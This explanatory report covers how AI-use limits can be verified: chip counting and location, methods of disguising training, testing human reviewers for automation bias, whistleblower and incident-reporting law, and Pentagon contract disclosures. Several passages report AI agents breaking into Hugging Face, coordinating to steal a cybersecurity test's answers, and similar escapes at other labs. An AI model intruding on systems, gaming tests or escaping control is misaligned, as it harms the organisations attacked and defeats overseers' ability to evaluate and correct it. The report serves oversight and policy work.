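| Locating chips by their response time | Servers in many places, and a key nobody can extract | 2 to 4 years |
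| A supervising processor beside each chip | Mass production of new hardware | 2 to 5 years |

Limiting the connections between chips works because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange large amounts of data, whereas answering users' questions does not. An operator could divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. Inspectors would check the cables and equipment without reading any code. Advances in training over slow connections could defeat the method, and strict limits might also block permitted work with images or video.

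A chip's response time can show roughly where it is, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of that server. Delaying the answer can make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. However, anyone who extracts the chip's private key can have another device answer in its place.

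The supervising processor would sit with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that erases the chip's signing key if someone tries to open the enclosure, and that could also disable the chip permanently. A simpler enclosure, which only shows that someone has opened it, could be ready sooner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that adapting existing methods for this simpler version would take one to three years and two to ten person-years of work.

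Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can compare the total computing available with the work they have verified to see whether enough is left over for a violation. This is difficult because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared training run of 10²⁵ operations that used 1.5 times as many. An operator could claim the extra operations were ordinary repetition but use them for something else.

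Measurements of electricity or network traffic can narrow the gap. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current a chip draws, and cites recordings in which training is hidden inside work declared as serving users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway that captures a cluster's network traffic for later checking. A state could still disguise training, for example by accepting a 20 percent slowdown. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting an inspector briefly read the code while recording the power use of approved work, then investigating any departures from that pattern.

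#### Later estimates

Some methods may be closer to ready for use than the survey suggested, at least against weaker opponents. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes locating chips by their response time as new to export control but possible with existing technology. It also proposes asking a buyer to return randomly chosen chips at short notice, which a buyer that had smuggled them elsewhere could not do. Both methods are meant to enforce American export rules, and the opponent there may be a trading company with fewer resources than a state.

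Baker and colleagues think verification methods based on chips and sensors will probably be possible to evade until research advances substantially. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start much sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), deals with this uncertainty by requiring operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. This would be effective but very expensive, so governments may be reluctant to agree.

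Hidden sites are likely to be the first weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that if violations come to need less computing, inspectors can still control known chips, but small sites become too hard to find. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the sites it has identified hold only 15 percent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could locate more of the chips.

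None of this would help the supplier in the invented example find 100 requests among a million. RAND's paper covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, and 100 requests would be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation in a single server's workload.

### Nuclear inspections in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has far more experience than anyone in AI at inspecting states that guard their secrets. Its position in Iran shows how little an inspection right may achieve without access. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and within weeks Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran's legal duties continued, and in November Radio Farda's *آژانس* reported that the IAEA insisted the Non-Proliferation Treaty still required Iran to report without delay on the material at the damaged sites. By then inspectors had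 visited some undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones.

A year later the inspectors had less access. After another war, which began in February 2026, they visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council that month, for the first time in 20 years. In November the IAEA was still asking for "incremental steps" towards a return.

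Inspectors estimated that before the war, on 13 June 2025, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that this is a historical estimate, and that the IAEA cannot determine the stock's present size, composition or location. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began, and inspectors were due there the next day. They have never seen it and do not know exactly where it is. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that satellite images show vehicles near the tunnels where diplomats suspect the plant is, but cannot show whether there is nuclear material inside.

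The IAEA used wording worth copying when it said it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material from peaceful use. Libnanews rightly treats this as a failure of control, not as evidence of guilt. In an AI contract, the monthly statement "unable to check" likewise records that a check could not be made, without alleging a breach.

The comparison works better for chips than for models. Uranium and AI chips are physical goods that need rare equipment to make, and an item at one site cannot also be at another. If the books show 1,000 chips and inspectors count 900, they know that 100 are missing. Model weights are a file that someone can copy without removing the original, so even a perfect count at the declared site would not detect a copy elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore argue that monitoring all use of a model requires knowing where every copy is, and that the most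 promising way to ensure this is to keep the weights in a few heavily guarded data centres. This is no longer possible for Llama, because its weights have already been released for download.

The comparison has limits even for chips. Making weapons material from Iran's stock would take further enrichment, whereas a chip can switch from permitted to prohibited work as soon as someone loads another program. Chips also emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them. As training methods improve, training a dangerous model takes fewer chips, so an agreement would have to keep lowering its threshold.

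### Purpose

The technical methods cannot distinguish between the two employees who match lists of people, one for an audit of benefit payments and the other for a forbidden surveillance project. Both use the same model, the same safeguards and about the same amount of computing. Attestation would produce equally valid reports for both, a zero-knowledge proof could confirm that the classifier passed both requests, and measuring electricity would not reveal the difference.

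The contract can require something easier to check than purpose. The attested program could refuse any request about a list of people unless an official outside the project had signed an authorisation for it. The supplier could then verify that every such request on that server had been authorised, without reading any of them. The signature is no safeguard if the official signs whatever arrives or belongs to the conspiracy. As with case numbers, someone with a clearance therefore has to check a sample against the files, and should also talk to the people involved.

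| Claim | Methods that can support it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran | Attestation; re-running a sample; zero-knowledge proofs for smaller models | Other copies on other machines |
| Which safeguards ran | Attestation of the safeguard and its settings | Whether the safeguard works, and requests that bypassed it |
| How much computing the party used | Chip counts, site inspections, power and network measurements | Hidden sites, and disguised work at known ones |
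| What the purpose was | Cleared inspectors with access to case files; interviews; sealed logs | False records, and instructions that nobody wrote down |

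## Testing whether a human reviewer can really oversee a system

An official who approves an AI system's recommendations usually has the authority to reject any of them, but authority is only one of the four requirements for using an oversight right. If the official has two minutes per case and sees only the system's conclusion, a wrong recommendation looks much like a right one. People who read automated flags or check an agency's case files can have the same problem. An organisation can measure this problem by planting known errors in reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

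### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the AI Act's oversight rule for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or policing. The provider must design the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
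- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

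The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch or requires anyone to measure the share caught.

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, kept the wording of Article 14 but postponed its application to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The rules cover older systems only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public agency that installs a recruitment tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore use it for almost three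 years before Article 14 applied.

### How often people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system did not point it out.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model. Their accuracy was 70.8 percent without the model and 82.6 percent with it. But physicians who had the right answer kept it only about 65 percent of the time when the model disagreed. They resisted wrong advice 92 percent of the time when it had no citation, but only 35 percent of the time when it had one. An interface that displays sources to help reviewers may therefore make errors harder to catch, unless they open the sources.

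*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts on judging whether more than 25 percent of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38. The paper reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7 percent (38 out of 560). That figure understates the problem for a reviewer, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right and so could not have misled the experts. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

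The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many approval screens also make corrections harder, because reviewers can accept a recommendation with one click but must fill in a form to reject it.

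A reasonable objection to much of the older evidence is that results from online workers probably exaggerate how often a trained official would give in to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were trying to finish quickly. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the bias was much weaker in other studies of that kind. But expertise clearly doesn't remove the problem, since the physicians and pathologists were experts too.

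### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a military system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 to identify suspected militants. According to Fortune (2024), the list of potential targets reportedly reached 37,000 people at one point, and Israeli intelligence knew that about one identification in ten was wrong. In an extract in Longreads (2024), an officer describes spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The officer said the human role was often no more than a "rubber stamp".

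According to Utrecht University, the report relied on six intelligence officers. None was named, and Fortune could not verify their accounts. The 20-second figure appears to come from one officer describing a personal routine, but +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* later attributed it to "intelligence officers" in general.

The Israeli military replied that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules of proportionality. It described Lavender as simply a database and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions, according to The Conversation. Both accounts could be true, because officers can skip an examination that the rules require. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly consistent and asks what analysis followed the system's initial assessment. *The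 Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while using it.

If the officer's account is accurate, what the officer checked matters more than how long the check took. Confirming that a target is male can catch a woman marked by mistake but has no chance of catching a wrongly marked man, however long the officer looks. If 10 percent of the whole list was wrong, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake.

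Another Israeli officer, quoted by The Conversation, said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Reviewing 37,000 targets at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take almost 6,200 hours, or a month's work for about 37 people. Ten minutes may be far too little for a decision to kill someone, but it would have let an analyst look at some of the underlying intelligence.

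### Whether a nominal reviewer is worse than none

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes the best-known case against relying on reviewers in this way. He surveyed 41 policies and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, a rule an agency can escape by adding someone who approves everything. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

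Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms, but frequently to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing.

A reviewer who catches few errors can be worse than no reviewer, partly because having one makes a flawed system easier to approve. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, and Green argues that it should have addressed those doubts directly or kept the scores away from judges.

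The other effect is that blame shifts to the reviewer. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief also blamed them, saying that "what failed was a horrible investigation". The detective and the commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the officers had not chosen to buy it. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

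Reed and colleagues say that when an AI system only advises, the regulated organisation remains responsible for preventing rubber-stamping through training and internal procedures. That protects a reviewer from blame if regulators enforce it, but it does not stop an employer from disciplining the person who clicked "approve".

Some reviewers do well. Green acknowledges an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. A reviewer who misses subtle mistakes can still be useful, for example by taking over when the system visibly breaks down.

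The argument depends on what the agency would have done without the reviewer. If it would have rejected the system, adding a nominal reviewer led to the system's use and all the resulting harm. If it would have used the system anyway, even a poor reviewer may prevent some errors. Green proposes that before adopting a system, an agency publish a written justification, including evidence that its human oversight works, and wait for public review and approval. He does not want agencies to drop the reviewer and let the algorithm decide.

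### Counting the errors a reviewer catches

An agency can produce some of that evidence itself. In the invented example, the agency uses the model to recommend whether to approve grant applications. A test of its reviewers could work like this:

1. Write 20 applications with wrong recommendations, based on errors the model has made or those that would do the most harm. Agree on the right answer to each in advance.
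2. Mix them into ordinary work over several weeks, so that reviewers meet them at normal speed. If one application in 100 is a planted error, the test needs 2,000 applications.
3. Tell reviewers that tests take place, but not when. Someone outside the team should keep the list.
4. Remove each planted case before it can affect a real payment.
5. Count a catch only if the reviewer changes the decision or refers it to someone else.
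6. Have a second team recheck a sample of real cases to see how many correct recommendations the reviewers overturned.

The fifth step matters because people can notice an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings, but rarely revised their own ratings afterwards. They caught 55 percent of the errors that were off by four points but only 29 percent of those off by two. A test that uses only glaring mistakes will therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

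Suppose the agency's reviewers catch 8 of the 20 planted errors. Their measured catch rate is 40 percent, but with so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 64 percent. Reviewers would catch 8 or more only 2.5 percent of the time if their true rate were 19 percent, and 8 or fewer equally rarely if it were 64 percent. Catching 80 out of 200 would narrow the interval to between 33 and 47 percent.

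Even this small test shows that a catch rate of 90 percent is very unlikely, but it is much less useful for measuring improvement. If the reviewers caught 14 of 20 after a change in procedure, the new interval would run from 46 to 88 percent and overlap with the old one.

The agency can also estimate how many real errors it is missing. If its reviewers corrected 12 real errors in the same month, a catch rate of 40 percent suggests that there were about 30 (12 ÷ 0.4), so about 18 got through. Given the interval around the catch rate, the total could be from 19 to 63. These estimates assume that the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones.

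Reviewers who catch 40 percent of a model's errors can still make an agency's decisions worse if they overturn too many correct recommendations. Suppose the model gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong, and the reviewers correct 20 of those errors and miss 30. If they also overturn 10 percent of the 950 correct recommendations, they create 95 new errors, and the agency ends up with 125 wrong decisions instead of 50. The reviewers reduce the total only if they overturn fewer than 20 correct recommendations, or about 2 percent. An agency that reports only how often its staff overrule the model cannot tell whether they are reducing errors or adding them.

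### What airport screening has learned

Airports have tested their screeners this way for more than 20 years. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener marks the bag as suspicious or lets it pass, and the software then reveals that the threat was artificial and records the result.

An important reason for showing screeners artificial bombs is that people tend to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers searching cluttered images missed about 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30 percent when only one in 100 did. Real bombs are far rarer than that, so the artificial ones keep screeners practised at finding them. An office test in which half the cases contain planted errors will therefore overstate how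 well reviewers do in ordinary work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which studies the time saved by AI drafting, also warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is.

Airports have also had to keep changing the pictures, because screeners learn to recognise those they have seen before. Each screener sees only a few artificial threats in a shift, so managers need months of results to judge an individual fairly. An agency with 20 planted cases should therefore use the result to judge its procedure, not to discipline whoever missed the most.

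The projected images test only how well someone reads an X-ray. To test the rest of the checkpoint, authorities send people through it with mock weapons. The grant agency could similarly follow a planted error after the reviewer has caught it, to see whether anyone corrects the payment or tells the supplier about the fault.

### Raising the catch rate

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Explanations help when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone, but they can otherwise increase over-reliance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. For a grant application, a link to the line of the accounts that supports a recommendation is likely to help a reviewer more than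 a paragraph of fluent reasoning.

Reviewers also need to know how often the system is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with language models as reviewers. When the reviewers were told the error rate in the drafts was 3 percent but it was really 30 percent, 29 of 40 reviews included no checks, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of cases. When they were told the true rate, every review included a check and no wrong figure reached the client. People may react less strongly, but an agency that tells its staff the system is almost always right should expect them to check less.

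Training alone is not enough to prevent automation bias. Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend having reviewers justify decisions in their own words and adding a deliberate pause before high-impact actions.

Few studies measure how much these changes slow down review. The times below are illustrative and assume a reviewer who now spends two minutes on each application and would need ten to decide it from scratch.

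| Change | Why it should help | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the recommendation | The reviewer has an independent answer to compare | 12 minutes per case; about 3 on average if applied to a random tenth, though the other cases get no protection |
| Add a second reviewer who cannot see the first one's decision | Two reviewers who each catch 40% would together catch 64%, if their mistakes are independent | Twice the staff time |
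| Link each claim to the record behind it, and require the reviewer to open one | Checking becomes easier than trusting | Perhaps 1 minute per case |
| Write a reason before approving as well as before rejecting | Approval is no longer the easy option | Perhaps 1 minute per case |
| Tell reviewers the measured error rate | They check more when the system is unreliable | 21 minutes more checking per draft in *Counting the Bandages*, with a 30% error rate |
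| Reduce the number of cases per day | Reviewers have time to look at the evidence | Halving the caseload doubles the time per case |
| Plant errors regularly and give immediate feedback | Errors become less rare, and reviewers learn what they missed | About 1% more cases |

If an agency cannot slow down every case, it can concentrate the slower checks on decisions that would do the most damage if they were wrong. It may want to drop individual review of routine cases. *Counting the Bandages* suggests that it should first carefully audit a sample of cases and find no errors, with a minimum sample size of three divided by the highest acceptable error rate. For a limit of 1 percent, the agency would need 300 error-free audits, or about 50 hours of work at ten minutes each. It would have to repeat the audits whenever the model changed. Once Article 14 applies, a high-risk system would still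 need some form of human oversight.

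## Getting information from employees, journalists and public records

An overseer can learn of breaches it hasn't found itself from other people who notice and report them. Political scientists call active searching "police patrol" oversight and reliance on reports "fire alarm" oversight. The terms come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which explains how the US Congress supervises federal agencies.

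### Police patrols and fire alarms

In "patrol" oversight, Congress reads agencies' documents, commissions studies, observes their work and holds hearings, according to Magazinnik's lecture notes, *The Bureaucracy* (2020). In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge agencies in court, then waits for them to complain.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress was making a rational choice when it relied on alarms, although critics thought it was neglecting its duty by patrolling so little. Members of Congress want to be re-elected, and a patrol takes time that may go to matters that don't bother any voter. An alarm directs them to a problem that someone cares about, after someone else has done the monitoring. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of student notes, summarises their argument that complaints also help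 when a law's goals are vague, because a violation may be hard to recognise until someone objects.

The supplier in the invented example could save hundreds of hours of reading a month by waiting for complaints, which takes almost no work.

But the argument assumes that someone outside the agency notices the harm and is free to speak. That person's motives matter too. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews research showing that people complain when an official wrongly refuses them a benefit but not when one is wrongly granted. Someone with extreme views may also raise so many alarms that the overseer stops listening. In the paper's own analysis of elections, an opponent's warning can be very informative, but only if voters can check it with almost no effort.

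### Who would notice secret use of AI

A company whose servers are attacked may notice quickly. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing, KQED reported. Hugging Face had security staff and could speak publicly.

People harmed by secret surveillance rarely have either advantage. If the agency in the example matches a list of protesters with location data, the protesters see no sign of it. A rejected grant applicant receives a letter, but may not know that a model recommended the rejection. Survivors of an airstrike know about the explosion but not about the software used to choose the target. The supplier may not know either. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that when Anthropic's Dario Amodei was asked whether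 the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

When a developer uses a model only internally, there may be no outside victim until something escapes. The remaining sources of information are employees and contractors, and the journalists they talk to, as The Guardian's sources on Unit 8200 did.

Suppose ten people at the agency know about the forbidden project, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 percent. A supplier that initially put the chance of a breach at 20 percent would lower its estimate to 13 percent after a year of silence. If the agency told only three people, the chance of a report would fall to 14 percent, and the supplier would lower its estimate only to about 18 percent. Colleagues who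 fear the same manager do not decide independently, so both the chance of a report and the drop in the supplier's estimate are probably smaller.

### Whistleblower laws

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the employees complained that AI companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law to provide specific protections in response.

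SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its whistleblower protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). These employees can report a substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" even if nobody has broken a law. The risk must be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it must arise in one of a few listed ways. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

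Other employees have some protection under California's general whistleblower law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that any employee can report a violation of SB 53, such as a false statement about safety. Contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models for dangerous behaviour, generally cannot rely on either law.

An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors every quarter. But LawAI expects that companies could often work out who had used the channel. The state's fine for retaliation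 is at most $10,000, so the threat of a lawsuit probably matters more.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive is broader, and under Article 87 of the AI Act it covers reports of breaches of that Act. In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect contractors. *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), an article from the California legal publisher CEB, described federal AI proposals as stalled that January.

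| | California | EU directive | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees; only safety staff for catastrophic risks that break no law | Employees, contractors, volunteers and former staff; also relatives who face retaliation at work | Employees and contractors, including former ones |
| Where they can report | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities; other government agencies for violations of law | The employer or a competent authority | The employer, federal authorities, Congress |
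| Going to the press | Not explicitly protected | Protected in some cases, such as imminent danger to the public | Not listed |

None of these would help much with the Pentagon's use of AI. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The EU directive leaves the protection of classified information to other laws, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

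It is too early to tell what SB 53's whistleblower protections have produced. California's attorney general must publish anonymised totals of employees' reports every year from 2027, but the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

### Duties to report incidents

The law can require a company to report its own safety incidents. Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

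The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of the law. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

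The threshold is high because three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury from stolen or altered weights, death or injury from loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In a commentary, LawAI thought the break-in might meet parts of this definition, but was much less sure that it met all of them.

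Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and none of these incidents triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The companies deserve some credit for disclosing them anyway, but a regulator that depends on voluntary disclosure cannot tell how many other escapes there were.

Waiting for deaths or enormous losses also defeats much of the purpose of a warning. A better rule would define a reportable incident by what the model did, such as entering a system it had no permission to use. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has proposed something close to this, a requirement that developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

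On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would expand incident reporting and let the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Other states may follow California, since New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), also concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

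The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider and can include serious harm to one person's health. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report such incidents without undue delay, but they can report only the incidents they notice.

### Freedom of information requests

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its documents, even if they have not noticed any harm, and sue if the agency does not produce them. The law does not cover a private company's own files, and agencies can withhold classified information and trade secrets.

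Public records requests can also be slow. Mintz (2025) describes a lawsuit against agencies including the Department of Housing and Urban Development. The agencies had acknowledged requests about their use of AI in making regulations but had allegedly missed the legal deadline for answering them.

The Intercept, an American news organisation, had more success with the Pentagon. With help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, it sued under FOIA and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. They concern agreements, each worth up to $200 million, that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, and later amendments to them.

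The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They would advise the department on its AI strategy, forecast risks from future models, and join its staff in simulated crises. In return, they could receive test data and briefings on military missions. A supplier might therefore learn something about intended uses, but the department would decide what to tell it.

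An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026 covers use on classified networks. It provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands (the headquarters that direct operations). The government redacted the entire section called "System Oversight", so readers cannot tell whether it lets OpenAI check on the department, requires the department to check on itself, or does something else.

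The Google and xAI documents contain no such section. This absence is weak evidence about their current contracts, because The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on those companies' classified work.

#### The disputed refusal clause

Document P00003 describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". Such a clause would weaken model refusals, one of the few safeguards that work without the supplier watching.

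OpenAI denied agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the department had removed it before signing. But The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the outlet's request had excluded drafts and that none of the released documents was marked as one. Both parties also signed a separate paper on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

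The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon gave three successive answers:

1. The lawyer first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed and executed version.
2. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard that confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate.
3. Days later, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

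In between, Pentagon official Trevor Tiedeman suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract. He promised a full explanation, then stopped answering questions. Another spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since drafts often contain terms that the other side later rejects. Bliss's statement is weaker support than it seems, because it would also be true if the parties had signed the clause on 6 February and replaced it three weeks later. Evans's denial rules that out, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for it. The February amendment for classified networks also has a section on Mission Models, whose text the government redacted. The Intercept disclosed that it is suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case, but the dispute here rests on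 government documents and on-the-record statements.

OpenAI had not released the full contract when TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* covered the story in September. Even after a lawsuit and hundreds of pages of documents, outsiders could not establish the exact wording of OpenAI's oversight right, which is the first step in mapping a limit. Without the wording, they could not tell whether the Pentagon was complying.

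The parties to a contract can prevent confusion about which version they signed by publishing the version number, the date and a hash of the complete text at signing. A judge with access to the unredacted file could then check whether an agency had produced the signed version. The parties could also agree on a public summary of the oversight terms, stating who may check what and who receives the result.

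### A channel for people bound by secrecy

An engineer at a combatant command might see a breach that no journalist or records request would uncover. But the engineer could face prosecution for giving classified details to a reporter, or to a manager without clearance. The engineer needs someone who may lawfully hear the details and does not answer to the people running the project.

An inspector general could gather this information. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* describes inspectors general as the internal audit officers of federal agencies. They can respond to complaints and begin audits of their own. US law protects defence contractors' employees who tell an inspector general or a member of Congress about certain kinds of wrongdoing, including violations of law related to a contract. Separate rules apply to intelligence agencies. The protected categories do not clearly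 include lawful surveillance that only the supplier's contract forbids, which is the use Anthropic worried about.

Inspectors general also have limited independence and power. They can recommend changes but cannot order an agency to make them. The defence secretary can block some of their investigations on national security grounds, although Congress must be told. The president can dismiss them, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's.

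Legislative committees are outside the executive branch and can summon officials and influence budgets. In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin (2023) found that Congress oversees the executive more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. But secrecy weakens the incentive that McCubbins and Schwartz relied on. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees and their chairs can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents. They get little of that benefit from a classified finding they cannot discuss. A chair from the president's party may also not want to embarrass the administration.

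A complaint can also get stuck between the two bodies. In 2019 the intelligence agencies' inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld it from Congress.

A supplier and an agency could set up a channel that accounts for these weaknesses. Some of the terms below might need legislation, because a contract cannot grant clearances or require a committee to act.

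1. Name two recipients in different institutions, such as an inspector general and a legislative committee's cleared staff. Let people go directly to either, without a manager's permission.
2. Cover everyone who might notice a breach, including the agency's employees, the supplier's engineers, the integrator's staff, contractors and people who have left.
3. Protect any report that someone reasonably believes shows a breach of a numbered limit, even if the use was legal.
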